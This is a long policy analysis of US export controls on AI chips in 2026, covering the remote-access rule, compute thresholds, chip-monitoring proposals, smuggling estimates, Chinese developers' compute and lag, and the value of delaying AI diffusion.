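Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The government considers buyers there unusually likely to divert chips to someone else. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies are exempt in the five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users, are also exempt. Data centres will find this exemption hard to police, because the same chips can also train a language model.

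The rule's effect depends on what the supplier knows. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", which extends to a customer's indirect owners. A shell company with a well-hidden Chinese parent could still pass this check. Another gap, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman, is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This is probably because a sale within the country is not an export.

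The details could change. The department issued the rule without consulting the public first and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be the main points of dispute.

### What 12 million TPP can train

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP gives about 760 chips, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days, the H100s would perform

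760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The table shows how long the same chips would need for some actual and hypothetical training runs, using Epoch AI's estimates for the last four.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of a rival's answers | 2 × 10^22 | 18 hours |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 12 days |
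| DeepSeek-R1, including V3 | 4 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

The largest runs at the end of 2026 are probably even bigger. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent, less than a tenth of MiniMax's annual spending on research and development compute. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect any serious Chinese developer that relies on one foreign data centre. Developers that stay under it still have ample compute for distillation and much algorithmic research. For example, a run at the 10^21 FLOP cap in Barnett's test would take less than an hour on 760 H100s.

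The 2.3 × 10^24 figure assumes that the developer uses its chips efficiently. At 25 per cent of peak speed, the total falls to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and R1 would take eight months to train. Training with 8-bit numbers would raise the total. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both, so a developer that can use 8-bit numbers throughout could get nearly twice the FLOP from the same allowance. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit numbers.

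Because the threshold counts processing performance, better chips don't give a customer more compute under it, but better training methods let the customer do more with the same compute. GPT-5 took about 28 times as much compute as the threshold allows in 90 days. If better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally good model tenfold each year, a customer at the threshold could train one in 90 days from about January 2027. If they cut it threefold each year, the date is August 2028. A fixed threshold therefore only delays a customer that wants to reach an existing capability, but it prevents the customer from keeping up with the frontier using that data centre alone, because the leading developers will keep adding chips.

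The remote-access rule also fits awkwardly with the January one because, on paper, the United States could approve far more compute inside China than it lets Chinese companies rent abroad without permission. A million H200s, each about as fast as an H100, have roughly 1,300 times the computing power at which a foreign data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese customers.

### Controls on the models themselves

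In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control finished models by ordering Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced ones, from the Mythos and Fable lines. The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as users abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity* that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. The interruption had ended by 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public.

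Five months after that order, the department's November rule abolished the only standing export category for model weights, along with most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created the category. The change made little practical difference because the department had not enforced the framework. But developers now have no general rule for when they need a licence to send weights abroad, and the department can still impose a requirement on a particular company, as it did in June.

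Licences for chips and licences for models affect different ways that capabilities spread. A government that restricts a model's paid interface can cut off users, including would-be distillers, within days, but this has no effect on a rival with its own chips. In this case, the restriction would have done little against Chinese distillers, who were allegedly already evading Anthropic's own ban.

### Thresholds and caps for training runs

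Governments can also regulate training runs directly. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above a threshold, and cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and about 130 times the computing power in the remote-access rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

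These measures created duties above a certain size but did not forbid any training run. They relied on developers and cloud companies to report their own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer had used.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP already misses some strong models. Epoch AI estimates that R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took less compute than that to train, although Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 as frontier models grow, but the higher threshold would probably exclude GPT-5 too.

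A single compute threshold cannot serve both of the purposes people have for it. It would have to rise with the largest training runs to identify the developers who may create new capabilities, but fall as methods improve to stop others from reaching a dangerous capability that already exists. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the list of controlled technologies periodically, which helps only if the government has decided which of the two purposes it is pursuing.

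A true cap would make a large run impossible. One idea in Sastry and colleagues' survey is to limit how fast chips exchange data with chips outside a small group. Small jobs would run normally, while a job spread over thousands of chips would spend most of its time waiting for data. The H800 chip provides a rough test of this idea. Its links ran at less than half the speed of the H100's, and DeepSeek still used it to train a model that came close to o1. A cap would need much slower links, which would also hamper many legitimate users. Another idea is multiparty control, under which several parties would have to consent before a very large run could start.

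### Checking customers and chips

For any of these limits to work, someone has to find out who is using how much compute. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a scale from deployable to speculative. His ratings for the main monitoring methods are as follows.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | They miss privately owned chips and purchases from other cloud companies |
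| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now, if customers cooperate | Nobody has tested it systematically on customers who disguise their work |
| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | AI training can look like climate simulation |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can divide its order among companies or countries |
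| Counters or usage limits inside chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Identity checks need no new hardware, and the 2026 export rules already require some. A cloud company can also count the hours a customer uses without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer at the remote-access threshold would use about 1.6 million H100-hours in 90 days, and the company could set a warning at half that amount. But each company sees only its own share of a customer's use, so someone would have to combine the records of competitors in several countries, some of which may not want to help the United States.

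The software that recognises training reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model in a cooperative setting, but it would still raise many false alarms if training runs were rare. If one job in a hundred were a training run and the software were wrong about 5 per cent of jobs of every kind, it would raise about five false alarms for each real run it found. An inspector could use the results to decide where to look first, but they would hardly justify a penalty.

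Electricity monitoring works best for very large sites. The 760 H100s at the remote-access threshold draw roughly half a megawatt, or perhaps a megawatt with their servers and cooling, which is less than many ordinary data centres use. An inspector could find a frontier developer's campus from its power use or heat, but a cluster of this size would be harder to find.

Location verification would address smuggling. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can already sign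 messages, so if nobody can extract the key, this method may need only new software and a network of servers. But it reveals only where a chip is, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip over a network.

Limits on use would need new hardware to be secure, unlike limits on location. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks on each chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. When it runs out, the chip stops working until the owner gets another licence. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. A second design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it monitors everything going in and out. This design is easier to protect, but the whole system fails if someone breaks into the processor. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it would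 slow the chip.

A cheaper option is to use the H100's existing counters, which track operations and data transfers. Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. They could be good enough for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies started now, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, China may learn to make competitive chips without them, and owners of older chips could keep using those. Methods would also improve. Even at a threefold improvement each year, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would fall from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 10^24 in five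 and a half years. That is less than the remote-access threshold allows in 90 days, so on-chip limits would probably arrive too late to keep today's capabilities from spreading. They could matter more for capabilities that don't exist yet, or for a treaty, where Ansari argues it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with nuclear inspections.

### Training across several sites, and compute used after training

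A developer might also avoid a limit on each data centre by dividing its work among several. Suppose it rents 760 H100s at each of ten unrelated sites and trains a model with 32 billion parameters. If each site processes 4 million tokens per training step, the computation for each step takes about 2.6 seconds. The sites then have to exchange their changes to the model. At two bytes per parameter, sending these 64 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 51 seconds, so the chips would be idle 95 per cent of the time.

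If the sites exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the waiting adds just 4 per cent. Some training methods communicate this infrequently, though the model may learn a little less from each token. Ten sites would provide about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, four times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

The government could argue that these sites are "linked" and count them together. But a supplier needs a licence only if it knows how a data centre will use the chips, and each operator may know nothing about what its customer rents elsewhere. Splitting a run also takes skilled engineers, and each contract gives investigators another chance to notice. It is probably realistic for a large developer that is somewhat short of compute, but it is much less realistic as a way to assemble the equivalent of 100,000 chips, which would take more than 130 sites.

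Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites than ordinary training is, because each site can generate attempts at tasks without exchanging anything with the others. Each site needs an occasional new copy of the model and sends back mostly text. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, limits on individual sites will constrain them less.

Developers and users also spend more compute on running models, for example to let them reason for longer before answering. A training FLOP threshold leaves this compute out, so it becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. A limit on chips restricts both uses, since a chip that is serving users can't train a model at the same time. But each answer takes so little compute that a modest number of chips can produce many at once. At a tenth of their peak speed, 760 H100s could generate more than a million tokens a second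 with a model that uses 32 billion parameters on each token, enough for over 20,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A customer that would need seven months to train Kimi K2.5 on those chips could download the finished model and run it at that scale almost immediately.

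## What happened to Chinese developers as access was limited

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, which is long enough to look for effects on Chinese developers. But the controls make a poor natural experiment because there is no comparison group. No other country has companies with the same money and talent as China's and unrestricted access to chips. Enforcement was also partial. Rumours of the first rule gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips, and the US government then changed the rules almost every year, sometimes loosening them.

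The timing of the controls also makes their effect hard to judge. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and companies everywhere began to spend more on language models. Chinese models have improved enormously since then, but they probably would have under any chip policy. Judging the controls requires knowing how much sooner Chinese developers would have reached the same capabilities with more chips, which depends on how many chips the controls kept from them.

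### How much compute China still obtained

Chinese developers can buy American chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent chips abroad or use chips made in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that these four sources together provide about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100), with a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers have supplied 20 million in total, so China would have access to about a seventh.

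Estimates of China's share of AI compute are smaller under narrower definitions. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent from others.

A second analysis from ChinaTalk estimates China's chip total from the amount of AI computing the country does. The estimate depends on the share of chips working at any moment, which the analysis assumes is 20 per cent, with a range of 10 to 30. Nobody knows the total to within a factor of two, because China would have twice as many chips as the central estimate if the true share were 10 per cent, and a third fewer if it were 30 per cent.

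**Smuggled chips.** Smugglers usually use a middleman in a third country, who buys servers and re-exports them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to trace nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had reached China this way by the end of 2025, about a quarter as many as China had bought legally or made itself. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

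In Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling increased the stock of compute in China by more than half. If compute alone determined the lag and effective compute at the frontier grew 12.6-fold a year, the formula that converts a compute gap into a lag implies that the smuggled chips would have shortened the Chinese lag by roughly two months. Across Epoch AI's interval, the reduction ranges from one month to four.

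SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure for a later date, with Nanos and colleagues reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so that much power would run over 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation, since China lists the country where goods were made and Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China records it as coming from Taiwan, but Taiwan records it as going to Malaysia. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But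 the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much.

Nanos and colleagues put the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs $400,000, that would buy about 220,000 chips, or roughly half a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a similar but smaller mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling seems to have grown quickly, although the two analyses don't cover the same routes.

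The authorities knew about some of this and were slow to act. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation and for months had put off blacklisting the company. The department blacklisted it and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November.

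**Rented chips.** Chinese developers could legally rent chips until November 2026, and large American companies were among the suppliers. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. According to Data Center Dynamics, ByteDance rented chips in the United States from Oracle.

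By 2026 remote access had become one of China's main sources of compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts it at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before the remote-access rule. The American government seems to have been unsure of the volume. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was still mapping these rentals in August, after the release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

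A rented chip is somewhat less useful to a developer than one it owns. Tom's Hardware lists the drawbacks of renting as limited allocations, delays in sending data across borders, queues and less freedom to adapt the system. But a developer that can rent a big enough cluster for long enough can still train a large model without much trouble.

**Chips bought legally.** After the 2023 revision ended sales of the H800, Nvidia sold China a slower chip, the H20. When Washington began to require licences for the H20 too, Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of stock. The best evidence of unmet demand came in January 2026, when the faster H200 became available case by case. IFP cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the reported orders amount to more compute than Epoch AI's figures suggest Chinese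 companies had accumulated by the end of 2025.

Those orders strongly suggest that the controls had kept a great deal of compute from Chinese buyers. Some of the orders were probably inflated, because buyers who expect rationing ask for more than they need. The Chinese government also discourages purchases of American chips to build up its own industry, so U.S. controls aren't the only cause of the shortage.

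Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times. IFP calculated that with no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage in chips produced during 2026 would be between 21 and 49 times. IFP counts a single year's production and the others count all compute in use, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that China owes much of its present position to American-designed chips.

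### Chips made in China

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two Chinese companies are now set to dominate it. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take about the share Nvidia once held.

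Market share is a bad measure of how much compute China has. If Nvidia sold nothing there, Chinese chipmakers would have 100 per cent of the market however few chips they made.

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that it had shipped 507,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Many used stockpiled processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was expected to raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month, so a lack of processors probably doesn't limit its output.

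Memory is a tighter constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making this memory in volume. Huawei was shipping high-bandwidth memory under its own name without disclosing who made it.

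Forecasts of Chinese chip output differ widely. According to an article reposted on the forum SemiWiki, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January rule could let China buy 890,000 H200s. This was more than double the number of chips that Chinese manufacturers were expected to make in 2026. That implies Chinese output of fewer than 445,000 chips, little more than half of what SemiAnalysis had forecast for Huawei alone a year earlier. Shrinking stockpiles of foreign processors and memory could explain a fall, but the two organisations may be counting different things.

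Chinese chips are also slower. The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, compared the companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, Huawei's 805,000 chips would equal at most about 160,000 of Nvidia's best. From the same plans, the Council projected that the gap would widen to 17 times by 2027 and that Huawei's next chip would be less powerful than its current one.

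*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of Huawei's Ascend 960 will now arrive nine months early, so the 2027 comparison is partly out of date. At the same event, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI adds that China's domestic chip supply has been split among many developers and has had many defects. Both problems make it harder for any one company to assemble enough working chips for a frontier training run.

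### What the shortage did to developers

The chip shortage first became visible in the companies' services. Lim (2024), in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, describes Chinese companies limiting what customers could do because they lacked chips. This effect is easy to overlook when comparing models, because a company with too few chips can protect its training runs by serving fewer people. Its best model may then look nearly as good as before while its business suffers.

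Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek released R1 six months later. R1's success doesn't contradict his statement, because R1 came close to matching a model that already existed, and Liang may have been thinking of what it would take to go further. He also had some incentive to blame the bans, as any executive does when explaining why a rival is ahead.

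Other Chinese companies lack money as well as chips. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, attributed the compute shortage, especially at start-ups, to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, or about four and a half times as much per year. If that ratio is typical, more than half of the sevenfold gap in compute (on a logarithmic scale) might exist without any controls. This is a very rough inference, since Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought the chips it wanted.

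Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards ways to save compute, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them without retraining every parameter. They also counted how often developers "forked" open language-model projects on GitHub, that is, made their own copies to modify. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

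The announcements often came at busy times for AI, so the difference between the two countries is more informative than the Chinese rise alone. Jin and colleagues present these results as associations, not proof that the controls caused the change. China had encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls, and a company that sells cheap models has commercial reasons to study efficiency with or without them. The study measures activity, so it can't show how much compute the research saved.

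Efficiency work has not given Chinese developers a lasting lead, partly because they publish so much of it that American companies can use it too. Their best models have stayed some months behind the best American ones. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be growing, which is some evidence that it is, since he had good reason to sound confident. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was much less sure about the longer run.

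### November 2026

Conditions changed abruptly in the autumn of 2026. Shortly before the remote-access rule, Nvidia itself began to limit rentals. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese use. Downing also reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, among Nvidia's best chips, had risen to $2.8 million.

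After the rule took effect, prices outside China, by contrast, fell. The Business Times cites an index showing that the price of renting a B300 dropped from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes Asian operators trying to find American customers. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for data centres with Chinese tenants.

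A fall of 7 per cent in under four weeks could have other causes. But chips have become scarcer inside China while operators nearby are looking for customers, as one would expect if the controls had started to work.

The same Business Times article, a Reuters report based on unnamed people familiar with the companies, gives the clearest account of the effect on developers. According to the article, Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would stretch the interval between major releases from six months to 12 or more. If development time is inversely proportional to compute, Moonshot gets at least half its compute from abroad. The relationship is surely not that exact, since a company short of chips would cancel its less promising experiments first.

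Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule could have had much effect, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, it will be a good example of a developer using know-how in place of scale, though Z.ai evidently still wants the larger model.

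Some observers already predict a longer lag, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. These forecasts are plausible but were still untested in early December, because no model trained wholly under the new restrictions had appeared.

### Two forecasts of the compute gap

Rhodium Group modelled two possible American policies. Under a "transactional" policy, the US government lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium compares the total compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

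Strict enforcement doubles the American advantage in 2027 from six times to 12 times. What happens by 2030 depends on how many chips China can make. The last two columns below convert Rhodium's ratios into lags for slower and faster growth in the frontier's effective compute, again assuming that only compute matters.

| Policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Lag in 2030 at 12.6-fold growth | Lag in 2030 at 50-fold growth |
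|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 | 5 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 | 3 | 5 months | 3 months |
| Strict | Weak | 12 | 17 | 13 months | 9 months |
| Strict | Strong | 12 | 5 | 8 months | 5 months |

The differences between these lags are more useful than the lags themselves. Distillation and copied methods have kept followers closer to the leaders than one would expect from their compute, and a national chip total is a poor guide to how many chips any one developer has.

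At the slower growth rate, and before rounding, strict enforcement adds almost six months to the lag in 2030 compared with the transactional policy if China's production stays weak, and about two and a half months if production grows quickly under both policies. Strict enforcement looks much worse if it causes that growth. The choice is then between strict enforcement with strong production and a transactional policy with weak production, and the gap in 2030 is fivefold in both cases. Strict enforcement would have widened the gap for a few years, and after that China would have a much larger chip industry.

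Rhodium thinks something between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House could keep Washington from committing to either. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the government first stops smuggling and unregulated rentals. Washington would struggle to sell access to compute on its own terms if Chinese companies could get the same compute elsewhere without its permission.

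### Did the controls fail?

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were clearly failing within their first year, citing progress by Huawei and SMIC. Many more people came to agree after DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, because the controls were supposed to keep China from building models like these.

DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for sale in China, and Kimi K3 led American officials to look into rented chips. The success of the two models shows that the rules left plenty of compute within reach, so neither is good evidence about what a real shortage would do.

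In 2025 SemiAnalysis changed its view, saying that limits on China's access to compute had existed "only on paper" because countries without restrictions re-exported restricted chips to China. The smuggling estimates partly support this. If 660,000 of the roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China were smuggled, the controls failed to keep out a large number of chips, but they still left Chinese companies with far fewer than they tried to buy in January 2026.

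The argument that the controls were never tested can be used to explain away almost any disappointing result, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. A policy also has to be judged by how governments actually enforce it. If officials needed four years to deal with rentals that newspapers were reporting, leakage is part of what chip controls do in practice. The argument is better as a claim about compute than as a defence of the policy. It means that nobody can conclude from the Chinese record that developers do well without chips.

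Heim questions judging the controls by whether Chinese models match American ones. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he expected Chinese models to catch up that year, but argued that the American advantage lay in total compute, which determines how widely a country can use AI once it has good models. He somewhat overestimated China's progress, but the rationing of 2024 fits his argument. If he is right, the controls are also harder to evaluate, because no index measures how much useful work each country's AI does.

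Critics such as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accept that compute matters but argue that the controls will make America lose its influence over China's supply. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) quotes him comparing the policy to the one that, in his view, drove the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world. On this argument, Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips learn to use Huawei's, Huawei earns the money to improve them, and American controls eventually have nothing left to restrict. Nvidia would gain from more sales to China, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

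But China's drive for self-reliance predates the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to the Five-Year Plan that began in 2016. IFP argues that American sales would add to Chinese chip production without replacing it. Huawei's admission that it can't meet demand supports this for now, since a company that sells every chip it makes loses few sales to Nvidia. Huang's argument is stronger in the long run. Banning a competitor makes investors more confident that a new factory will have customers, and developers who have rewritten their software for Ascend chips may not switch back to Nvidia.

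### What to watch for in 2027

The first question is whether access really fell. Trade statistics will show whether expensive servers still reach China through third countries, and chip prices in China will show how scarce chips are. If black-market prices drop back towards the normal price while Chinese companies keep announcing large models, they have probably found other suppliers, and the effect of a real shortage will remain unknown.

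If access did fall, the lag is informative only for models that developers trained mostly under the new rule. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so those models are unlikely to appear before the second half of that year. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. A successor in January 2027 would fit Moonshot's usual schedule and would be little evidence of the rule's effect, because most of the work would predate the rule. A release in July 2027 or later would match the company's own forecast.

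The formula predicts that doubling the compute gap would add three months of lag, which is less than the difference between lag estimates from different sets of benchmarks. To have much chance of detecting the increase, analysts would need to repeat the same private tests, as CAISI could. If the lag stayed at its present level through a severe and well-documented shortage, that would be strong evidence against the claim that compute limits followers. A clear increase would support the view that the earlier controls were never properly tested.

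Safeguards against distillation tightened at almost the same time, which makes it harder to tell whether lost compute caused a developer to fall behind. Comparing developers could help. ByteDance reportedly forbade distillation of rivals' models in 2023, so losing access to Claude's answers should affect it less than Z.ai. If ByteDance also falls behind after losing rented chips, compute is the likelier cause, but if only the companies accused of distillation fall behind, the safeguards probably mattered more. Developers that train mainly on chips inside China offer another comparison, because the remote-access rule should barely affect them.

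The argument about self-reliance will take longest to settle. Chip factories take years to plan and build, so Chinese output in 2027 will mostly reflect decisions made before the new rule, and a sudden rise that year would not show that the rule caused it. High-bandwidth memory is the best early indicator. If a Chinese manufacturer begins producing it in volume, Rhodium's strong-production scenarios become much more likely, and strict enforcement will have less time to make a difference.

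## What a delay could do about the harms of diffusion, and what it costs

If chips alone determined how far Chinese developers lag, strictly enforcing American export controls would leave them roughly two and a half to six months further behind in 2030 than a looser policy would. The value of that delay depends on which harm it postpones and what other people do in the meantime.

### Which actors a limit on compute reaches

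People who want to slow diffusion worry about three harms. Many small actors, such as fraudsters or terrorists, could misuse a capable model. Rival states could use one for military purposes. Competition could also leave the leading developers too little time to make their models safe.

Small actors don't train frontier models, so a limit on training compute affects them indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models they download. If Z.ai needs six more months to train a model with some dangerous skill, everyone who would download it has to wait six more months too. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The indirect protection lasts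 only while every developer willing to publish such a model is short of chips, and Amazon, which already publishes weights, isn't short of them.

Export controls do affect rival states, and their supporters often justify them on military grounds. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But a government can give its armed forces first claim on the country's chips. ChinaTalk estimates that 2.8 million H100-equivalents are available to China. One per cent of these, or 28,000, could run more than 700,000 agents at once at the speeds assumed earlier for a model with 32 billion active parameters. A shortage would therefore constrain very large military projects, or AI use across a whole economy, much more than it would constrain a priority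 programme.

The military value of a short lead is also uncertain. In *The Race to What?*, a personal newsletter post, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Armed forces usually take years to adopt new equipment, so a few months' lead in models probably matters less to them than total computing power does.

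Of the harms of diffusion, a limit on compute most directly addresses the race between developers, because the companies close behind the leaders need many chips. The benefit of slowing those companies depends on whether the leaders use their extra time for safety.

### Few can build a model, but many can run one

The best argument for acting at the development stage is that running a model costs much less than creating it. In the Rethink Priorities case studies, Cottier estimated what several uses of a model like GPT-3 would cost in 2022.

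| Use | Compute | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 150 million words in a day with one copy of BLOOM | $240 | One very good computer science graduate for three months |
| Writing the same amount through OpenAI's paid interface | $4,000 | Almost none |
| Writing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year | $160,000 | $250,000 |
| Helping a million software developers to write code | $2 million | $500,000 |
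| The largest viable deployment | $2.6 million | Not estimated |

Cottier estimated that compute for the largest viable deployment would cost 20 per cent as much as developing the model, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 68 per cent. Most harmful uses would be far smaller. The tweet-writing campaign, for example, would take only about 1 per cent of the development cost. He concluded that anyone trying to limit diffusion should concentrate on development, where the barriers of compute and talent are higher.

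Models now use more compute per task than GPT-3 did, because they reason at length and work as agents, but a single task is still cheap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute for a simulated network attack that uses 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, the attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures exclude the attacker's labour and the cost of getting access to a real target.

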